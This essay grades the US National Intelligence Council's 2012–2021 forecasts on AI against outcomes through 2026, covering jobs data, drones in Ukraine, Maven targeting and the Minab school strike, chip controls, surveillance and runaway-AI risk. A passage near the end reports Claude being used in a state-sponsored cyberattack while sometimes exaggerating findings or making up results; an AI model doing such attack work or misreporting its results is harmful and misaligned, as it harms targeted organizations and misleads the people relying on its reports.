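Failing to foresee large language models was excusable in the 2012 report and somewhat less so in the 2017 report. By the time the third report came out in March 2021, however, published research already pointed to them. The scaling paper by Kaplan and colleagues was over a year old. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had already reported in 2017 that errors in translation, speech recognition and image classification fell predictably as they added training data. In October 2020 Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar regularities for images, video and mathematical problems.

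These papers measured prediction error, which is not a direct measure of useful skills. But OpenAI's GPT-3 paper also showed skills appearing as models grew. Of the eight model sizes OpenAI trained, the largest added two-digit numbers correctly every time. The next largest, about a thirteenth of its size, did so roughly half the time, and the smaller ones rarely did. A careful reader could have concluded that bigger models might acquire further abilities.

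It is much less clear that such a reader would have forecast the speed of progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned skilled forecasters to predict how well AI would do on four tests by the following June. They had access to all the published work on scaling and were paid for accuracy. They predicted a score of 12.7 percent on competition mathematics, but the best model reached 50.3. They also underestimated the score on a broad test of academic knowledge, predicting 57.1 percent when the actual result was 67.5. They overestimated the score for recognizing actions in short videos, predicting 88 percent when the result was about 75.

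The NIC can't fairly be blamed for failing to predict ChatGPT or machine proofs. But it could have called language models a wild card, as it did with quantum computing in 2012 on much weaker evidence.

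## Expected and actual effects on jobs and growth

AI systems could write and program before robots could fold laundry, so office workers should have felt the effects of AI before most manual workers. There are signs of this among young Americans, but the US economy as a whole looks much less affected. In November 2026, four years after ChatGPT came out, unemployment was 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

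The NIC made five main economic claims about AI and automation in the three reports:

- Automation will mainly hurt low- and semi-skilled factory workers in rich countries (2012).
- AI and automation threaten white-collar jobs too, which would squeeze wages and income-tax revenue (2017).
- Poor countries will find it harder to develop by the usual route, which starts with cheap factory labor (2017).
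- AI will eliminate some jobs and probably create more, and retraining will help workers move between them (2021).
- AI could revive productivity growth, perhaps after a delay (2021).

Employment data can show whether these changes happened, but it is much harder to show that AI caused them. The same period included a pandemic, the fastest rise in US interest rates in four decades, and new tariffs.

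### Factory workers

US manufacturers employed about 12 million people when the 2012 report came out and about 12.7 million at the end of 2025. Factory employment had already fallen sharply before the report, from about 17 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in early 2010.

Robots were only one cause of those losses. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. On that estimate, robots eliminated a few hundred thousand jobs over the period. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues attributed the loss of about a million manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011 to imports from China.

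The NIC's warning about factory workers therefore fits the decade before the report better than the one after it. Robots may still have destroyed some factory jobs after 2012 even though the total rose, if some factories automated while others hired. The forecast also has four years left, until 2030, by which time Procter & Gamble plans to cut the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20 to 30 percent, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

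### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Blumenfeld's employer, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, records the job cuts companies announce and the reasons they give. Companies cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026 and for 214,218 since the firm began tracking this reason in 2023, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026.

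The monthly figures vary widely. Companies attributed a record 38,579 job cuts to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. The technology could not explain a 97 percent drop in five months, so the count probably depends heavily on when a few large employers announce cuts.

The figures also record the reasons employers give and do not independently measure the cause, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. An executive may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Some companies cut staff to pay for AI, which makes AI a cause of the layoffs even if no software takes over the work. The count can also be too low, because it misses jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled.

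Even if AI caused every layoff attributed to it, the total would be small. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, an ordinary month. All the layoffs attributed to AI since 2023 come to about an eighth of that number.

Announced job cuts for all reasons fell 41 percent in the first eleven months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. More than half of the drop came from government, which had announced unusually large cuts in 2025, so the decline is weaker evidence against an AI layoff wave than it seems. Technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than the year before.

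### Employment in the whole economy

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looked for AI's effects in the occupational mix (how workers are spread across occupations) rather than in what companies say. Its researchers reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ fewer people. They compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with earlier periods and found mostly stability. The mix had changed about as much as it did when personal computers and the early internet arrived, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

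In an October 14, 2026 update to its analysis, the Budget Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

This is good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because the occupational mix changes slowly and a small group of workers can be badly hurt without changing it much. The comparison with computers is only partly reassuring, because computers did eliminate a lot of clerical work over several decades.

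In June 2026, Goldman Sachs used its own model to estimate that AI was reducing job growth by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month in the industries it affects. Over a full year, that would come to less than 0.1 percent of US payroll employment.

A much larger estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and policy groups. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, find that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the 1.5 million figure assumes that a 15-year trend would have continued through the pandemic. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

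### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The study first appeared in August 2025 and now extends to June 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson had earlier co-written *Race Against the Machine* (2011).

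The study followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks an LLM could take over or speed up, and compared workers of different ages within each group. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

Total employment in these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent, so the economists agree with the Budget Lab that there is no widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent, while in the other three it grew about 10 percent. Dividing one by the other gives

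0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

which means that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap emerged because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in the exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, so the change barely shows up in layoff counts.

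Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on requests to Claude, which distinguish handing over a task from asking for help with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where people mostly use AI for help, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The economists suggest that LLMs are good at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down.

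These results are consistent with the Budget Lab's. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed workers amounts to at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample, which could easily be missed in a study of the whole workforce.

### AI or interest rates?

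Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the payroll study's explanation is wrong. They found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March of that year. Technology companies had hired heavily while rates were low, and the easiest way for a company to stop growing is to not hire beginners.

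Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the figure almost unchanged. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new results, they note that the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

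Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When the economists adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18 points shrank to 9. When they adjusted for interest rates, education and remote work together, 8 points remained, and the margin of error included zero. These results are hard to interpret. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure.

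There are two further reasons for caution. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys. The economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used one of those surveys to study the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found no spike in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, but it still did not rise significantly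 that summer.

This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. The survey counts a computer science graduate who works in a restaurant as employed, but she is missing from the payroll count of young programmers. Both studies could be right if young people are finding work outside the occupations they trained for. That would still be a loss for them, but a milder one than joblessness.

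AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office occupations, but it is unknown how much of the 19 percent is due to AI.

### Wages, profits and taxes

Employers have so far responded to AI by changing how many people they hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that AI has affected base pay. Goldman estimated that American wages were growing about 3.5 percent a year in late 2026, which it called subdued. Prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so average pay after inflation was slightly lower than a year earlier. This is weak evidence that AI is holding pay down, because inflation has many causes.

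The NIC's concern about wages seems better supported by the share of US income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, which has been shrinking since about 2000. That decline began about twenty years before LLMs, and economists have blamed it on globalization, weaker unions, the rise of very profitable large companies and older kinds of automation. AI may now be adding to the decline, but nobody has shown by how much.

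The US government taxes most wages more heavily than most profits, so it should lose revenue if income moves from workers to owners. Revenue has not fallen so far. Individual income taxes brought in about $2.7 trillion in fiscal year 2025, or nearly 9 percent of the economy, compared with an average of about 8 percent over the previous 50 years. People with high incomes pay much of this tax, and they also pay it on stock market gains. Some of the revenue therefore depends on the stock market boom, but it will be hard to tell how much unless share prices fall.

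### Growth from building and from using AI

In 2021 the NIC expected AI to raise growth by making workers more productive. So far, AI's most visible contribution to growth has come from building the data centers that run it. Goldman estimates that annual US investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP.

The 2.1 percent figure overstates how much AI investment adds to US GDP, because the United States imports many of its AI chips and servers. GDP measures production inside the country, so a chip from Taiwan counts as investment but is then subtracted as an import.

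The construction work has created jobs. Goldman puts employment in the building trades that serve data centers at 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Comparing this figure with the 208,000 layoffs doesn't show whether AI has created more jobs than it destroyed because, as Lichtenberg explains, the two numbers measure different things. The layoff figure counts announcements by companies that named AI, while the construction figure estimates how far a whole industry has departed from its usual growth. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished.

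Productivity has improved only modestly. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming has grown by roughly 2 percent a year recently, compared with an average of about 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. AI may explain some of the difference, but 2 percent is not unusual compared with earlier decades.

A likely reason is that most workplaces don't use AI yet. The Census Bureau found that 25 percent of US business establishments used it in late 2026. The growth estimate that the NIC cited in 2021 assumed that 70 percent of companies would use it by 2030. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, offers another reason. He argues that as AI takes over the core of a job, people spend more time checking and supervising the results, so speeding up a task does not speed up the whole job as much.

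Both explanations are compatible with the delay the NIC described, in which companies need years to reorganize around a new technology. Five years of data give little support to the NIC's productivity claim, but they do not disprove it.

### Poor countries

In 2017 the National Intelligence Council warned that AI and automation could limit "the usual route for poor countries to develop". In South Korea, China and other countries that took this route, people left farms for factories that made cheap exports, and wages rose as the factories moved on to more complicated products.

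The manufacturing route to growth had begun to narrow before modern AI. Dani Rodrik of Harvard showed in 2016 that manufacturing employment in countries that had industrialized recently was peaking earlier, and at much lower incomes, than it had in Europe. He called this premature deindustrialization and traced much of it to trade, as countries outside Asia struggled to compete with Chinese exports.

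Studies have found different effects of rich countries' robots on developing countries. Marius Faber found that robots in American factories reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that exported competing goods. But Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries bought more from developing countries after adopting robots, since factories that produce more also need more parts and materials.

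Individual countries have had equally mixed results. Vietnam has added millions of manufacturing jobs since 2012. In Bangladesh, clothing exports roughly doubled over about the same period while the industry's workforce stayed near 4 million, which suggests that factories need fewer people for the same output. Better sewing machines and larger orders could explain this without any AI.

LLMs are a more direct threat to a second route, selling office services to rich countries, as India and the Philippines have done. Call-center agents and programmers do much of their work in text, and their customers already deal with them remotely. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and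 beginners gained roughly twice that. A client could use the gain to improve its service or to pay for fewer agents.

Philippine outsourcing companies employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, more than before ChatGPT's release. In India, Tata Consultancy Services announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive denied that AI was the reason and said some workers' skills no longer fitted the company's needs. That explanation is hard to check, for the same reason as the claims of American companies that do blame AI.

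The 2017 warning therefore has some support, but mostly from trends that AI did not start. Few poor countries have payroll data as timely and detailed as ADP's, so hiring of young programmers in Bangalore or Manila could fall for some time before economists could measure it.

### Retraining and new jobs

The 2021 report contained one global jobs forecast whose deadline has passed, the World Economic Forum's estimate of how many jobs automation would create and displace by 2025. That estimate can't be checked, because no statistical agency records whether automation created a job.

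Even within one occupation, AI can reduce or increase the demand for workers. According to EconoTimes, the economist Jason Furman estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 staff when he led it. Casey Mulligan, another former economist at the council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had increased the demand for economists. An office may order more analysis when it becomes cheaper.

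Retraining has a mixed record. Benjamin Hyman studied a federal program for American workers displaced by trade and found that those who got help, mostly training, earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years than similar workers who did not, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. Workers displaced by technology also struggle to find new jobs. Goldman found that their job searches take about five weeks longer and that those aged 35 and over suffer most, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

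Retraining is also poorly suited to the most visible problem. The NIC had in mind workers whose old jobs disappear, but the payroll data point to young people who never get a first job in their field. They have just finished training but lack experience, which they would normally get from the jobs that companies have stopped offering. An employer who hires beginners and lets them learn would help them more than another course.

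### The wording of 2012 and 2017

The NIC's 2017 warning about white-collar work has proved more accurate than its 2012 warning about factories because LLMs do office tasks. A gap in hiring has appeared among programmers and customer service workers, while factory employment has held up. The 2012 forecast tied automation to robots, so it depended on machines becoming cheaper and more dexterous, whereas the 2017 warning covered AI of any kind.

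The NIC deserves only moderate credit for this prediction. The idea was already familiar by 2017, thanks partly to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's much-quoted estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The prediction was also broad, which made it more likely to come true.

It is too early to judge the NIC's 2017 warning that AI and automation "threaten to change industries faster than economies can adjust". The report looks ahead to 2035, and a threat can be real even if it never materializes. The word "adjust" is also vague. By one measure, an economy with 4 percent unemployment has adjusted, though young people who have sent out hundreds of job applications could reasonably disagree.

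Economic growth may also hide job losses from AI. Goldman's economists found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during recessions and did not recover afterward. They expect AI to follow the same pattern and eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers, although they forecast no recession for 2027. Lichtenberg contrasts this with a much more dramatic prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The data from the first year and a half show no sign of such a rise.

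The next recession should provide better evidence than another year of growth. If companies cut office staff and then rehire them when demand returns, the economy will have adjusted much as it did after earlier shocks. The NIC's warning will have come true if output recovers but those jobs don't, and the people who held them are still out of work or earning much less several years later.

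## Expected and actual effects on war, state rivalry and surveillance

In 2012 the National Intelligence Council expected robots to keep American soldiers out of the most dangerous places. In 2017 it expected attackers to rely more on cyberattacks, precision weapons and robots, and to disrupt infrastructure, social cohesion and basic government functions rather than defeat armies in the field. By 2021 it treated AI as both a source of military advantage and a possible cause of accidental war.

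### Drones in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, eleven months after the date on the last report. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* calls the war in Ukraine the first drone war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

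Most of these drones are cheap, and a person steers them through a camera. They fit the suggestion in the National Intelligence Council's 2021 companion paper on the battlefield that cheap drones might be enough to defend a small country. The council also thought ground robots would suit dangerous supply runs, and both armies now use them for that.

The 2012 forecast that robots would reduce soldiers' exposure to danger has proved only partly right. A drone pilot can work from a cellar several kilometers behind the front, but enemy drones have made the area near the front so dangerous that soldiers can hardly move there by day. The NIC wrote about robots in 2012 as if only the United States would have many of them.

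AI has a smaller role in these drones than the phrase "autonomous weapons" suggests. Jamming often cuts the radio link during the last part of an attack, so developers added software that keeps the drone aimed at a target the pilot has already picked. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

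Software that has to find the target itself does much worse. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Air Force Times, said automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The NIC's companion paper described this weakness with confusing input. In Ukraine, poor reliability seems to have held back weapons that choose their own targets at least as much as ethical concerns have.

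### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. To help choose targets, US commanders used the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have computers search drone video for possible targets.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. A commander selects a target on the screen, and the software proposes a unit to strike it, the munitions to use and the direction of attack. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. After a strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

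Since late 2024, Maven has also included Anthropic's Claude, which quickly scans and summarizes documents, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or at least one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 US targets in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. These averages don't show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many people can review targets at once and planners had prepared some of the list long before the war. They also don't show how many of the targets Maven suggested.

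Maven's errors are another reason for people to check its suggestions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software may have improved since, but if people have to correct many of its identifications, the military saves less time than it hoped.

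By 2021 at the latest, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) foresaw the use of AI in targeting and intelligence analysis, though it was partly describing the present. In that year's main report, it expected commanders to need algorithms to interpret sensor data, and the companion paper mentions AI for recognizing targets and supporting command decisions. Project Maven was already four years old by then, and Google had withdrawn from it in 2018 after its employees objected (Defense One, 2026).

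The 2012 report has a better claim to foresight. It described AI as a way to filter too much data, which fits Project Maven much better than anything the NIC wrote that year about military robots, although the NIC didn't connect the idea to war.

### A fast start and no decisive victory

In the main 2021 report, the NIC forecast that AI would give strong advantages to countries that built it into their armed forces. The war on Iran supports this if the advantage is finding and hitting targets quickly. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, reportedly told officials in Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Nearly nine months after those strikes, however, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

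The companion paper was more accurate about this than the main report. In it, the NIC wrote that future wars could be "extraordinarily violent from the outset, yet also protracted and inconclusive", and that leaders had often started wars in the mistaken belief that a new technology would win them quickly. The NIC also noted that weaker countries could do a lot of damage with cheap equipment, and gave the example of Iran's 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities with drones and cruise missiles, which briefly shut down more than 5 percent of the world's oil production.

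Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Maven can help a commander hit 1,000 targets, but it does not address whether destroying them will make the enemy give in.

The NIC's best-argued warning in 2021 was that fast, automated decisions could turn a limited clash into a full-scale war. The war on Iran did not start that way, since it began with a large attack ordered by President Trump. What the NIC wrote in 2017 fits somewhat better: robots, cyberattacks and precision weapons lower the threshold for starting a conflict because attackers put fewer lives at risk. The lower risk may have made Trump's decision easier, but nobody can show that he would have held back without such weapons.

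### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Defense One puts the total at 175. The building had once belonged to a military base. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that US intelligence had not updated its record of the site after it changed.

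The early reports mostly cleared AI of blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said the base was a fixed target that would have come from a list the military had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information placed a school on the site. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that even an internet search could have prevented it.

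Later reports described a larger role for Maven. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had also recorded that the site was a school, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the Pentagon's databases were not properly connected.

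Bloomberg then reported that Pentagon investigators had identified faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven as contributing causes of the strike. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* summarizes these findings, but its headline attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, a much stronger claim than the finding that reliance on the system contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

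These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The mistake was probably in the database before Maven used it, so AI did not invent the target. But software can present an old error in the same format as thousands of correct entries, and a reviewer in a hurry has little reason to doubt it. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine's output "automation bias".

The United States has made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because its databases still had the embassy at an old address. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what the military already does, and he wants armed forces to ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm. One such tool could automatically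 compare every target with public maps, which might have flagged the school.

A UN fact-finding mission focused less on the software. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the possibility that the missile had been meant for the neighboring base, and found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding that US forces aimed at the building does not show whether anyone involved knew it was a school. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November, so AI's exact role is still disputed.

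In 2021 the NIC asked what part people would have, "if any", in decisions that AI makes. The Minab strike suggests that this question was too simple. A person apparently approved the strike, but approval offers little protection if the reviewer has no time to check the evidence or cannot see the relevant note.

### Has early investment in AI given countries a lasting lead?

The National Intelligence Council expected early investors in AI to gain a disproportionate advantage. The United States and China led in 2021 and still do, but this is weak support for the forecast because five years is a short time and few other countries could have afforded to catch up. Early investment mattered less among companies. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and less than two years later it had one of the world's best-known models.

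The strongest evidence for a lasting lead concerns chips. On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The policy relied on a bottleneck in the supply chain, since only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. A competitor can't learn to build these machines by studying the finished chip. The NIC's argument for early investment depended on advantages like this, which are slow to build and hard to copy.

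Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 percent. The ratio is approximate, since their data covered a small part of the world's total and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines. It also doesn't show how much of the gap is due to export controls, because American companies have also spent far more on data centers.

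The best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than one would expect from a five-to-one ratio in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers have good engineers, and much of the research behind these models is public. Computing power may matter more for running models than for developing them, because a country with five times as many chips can run roughly five times as many AI agents.

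China has also gained influence because many of its developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. American companies use them too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model because it was good, fast and cheap.

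This supports the NIC's statement that new technology would spread quickly to nearly every region. The NIC had worried that China could exploit a dominant position in 5G networks to intercept communications or control data. An open-weight model gives its developer less leverage of that kind, because a company can run the model on its own computers and the developer can't switch it off. A Chinese model may still reflect Chinese censorship or contain hidden flaws.

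How far Chinese developers depend on American ones is in dispute. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

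DeepSeek has said it did not deliberately train its reasoning model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used contained text written by AI. Distillation is also a standard technique that American developers use on their own models. The number of exchanges does not show how much they improved a Chinese model.

If distillation explains most of China's progress, Chinese developers will struggle to overtake the models they learn from, and American companies could slow them down by guarding access to those models better. If it explains only a little, the American lead in models depends mainly on chips, money and continued research. Either way, a lead of about seven months is not the lasting advantage the NIC described. The American lead in computing power is closer to what the NIC described, but it depends on policy as well as early investment.

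### AI companies and the US government

The NIC expected conflict between technology companies and governments over foreign sales, and this happened with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigned against strict limits on sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a more powerful chip than it had been allowed to sell in China before. The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue.

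Anthropic, by contrast, sought to restrict its own government's use of its product. It insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. By May, Klare reported, the government had barred the company from military work and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

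The government allowed up to six months to carry out the ban. The war on Iran began the next day, when Claude was still part of Maven and the government could not easily do without it immediately.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had a similar result, since Palantir took over the work. A company that refuses to take part can't stop the government as long as a competitor is willing. The NIC was right that these companies have resources and influence comparable to those of some states. But their power over the US government depends on how many of them can supply the same thing. If only one company had a model good enough for the military, the government would find it much harder to reject that company's conditions.

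### Surveillance, deepfakes and cyberattacks

Evidence from China strongly supports the 2021 forecast that authoritarian governments would use AI to control their populations. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared local protests with government purchases of facial recognition and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. In places that had bought more, weather that favors protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

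This evidence shows an effect on what people did, whereas the NIC had counted the countries that own the technology. But it covers only China, which also has a large police force and extensive censorship. A government that buys the same cameras but lacks the police to act on the footage may benefit much less.

Deepfakes have so far affected politics less than the NIC feared in 2021. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI-generated content from the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to produce their own publicity. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the people who did intend to deceive could have made similar material cheaply without AI.

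The study can't rule out successful fakes that nobody noticed, and AI-generated video has become much more realistic since 2024. But it still suggests the NIC paid too little attention to the demand for false stories. People who already want to believe one often accept a crude edit or an old photograph with a new caption, so better fakes may not persuade many more of them.

The NIC was right about the direction of change in cyberattacks but gave a different reason for it. In 2021 it thought that greater connectivity would almost certainly make people, institutions and governments more vulnerable, because hundreds of billions of connected devices would give attackers more targets. It also wrote that AI would improve cyber defenses and weapons, without explaining how.

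In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. By the company's estimate, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only at a few important points. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up results, so the attackers had to check its work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to verify its account.

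The NIC focused on the growing number of targets, while this case concerns how much skilled labor an attack requires. A group that hands most of the work to AI can attack more organizations with the same staff, even if the number of connected devices does not grow. The NIC came closer to this idea in its 2012 passage on bots but did not apply it to cyberattacks.

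## What the three reports say about AI escaping human control

In its 2017 report, the National Intelligence Council named AI as a source of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In 2021 it listed "runaway AI" among such risks. Both passages are very short, and the council did not explain in either one how a machine could get out of control.

The 2012 report does not discuss AI escaping human control. The technological dangers that the National Intelligence Council described in it came from people. The Council expected precision weapons, cyber tools and biological weapons to spread until individuals and small groups could carry out violence on a scale previously limited to states.

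### One sentence in 2017

The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2017 that new technologies would raise basic questions about what it means to be human, and that differences in values would make it harder for countries to agree on rules. It added that existential risks from some of these technologies "are real, especially in synthetic biology, genome editing, and AI". The next paragraph moves on to how information technology will change work.

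The report's technology annex gives more detail, but mostly about biology. The NIC wrote that gene drives, genetic changes that can spread through a whole species, might be hard to contain after release. It also thought individuals might become able to make dangerous microbes for terrorist attacks. Either could plausibly cause mass death. The annex's discussion of AI and other information technology covers data protection, lost jobs and misinformation, none of which threatens human survival.

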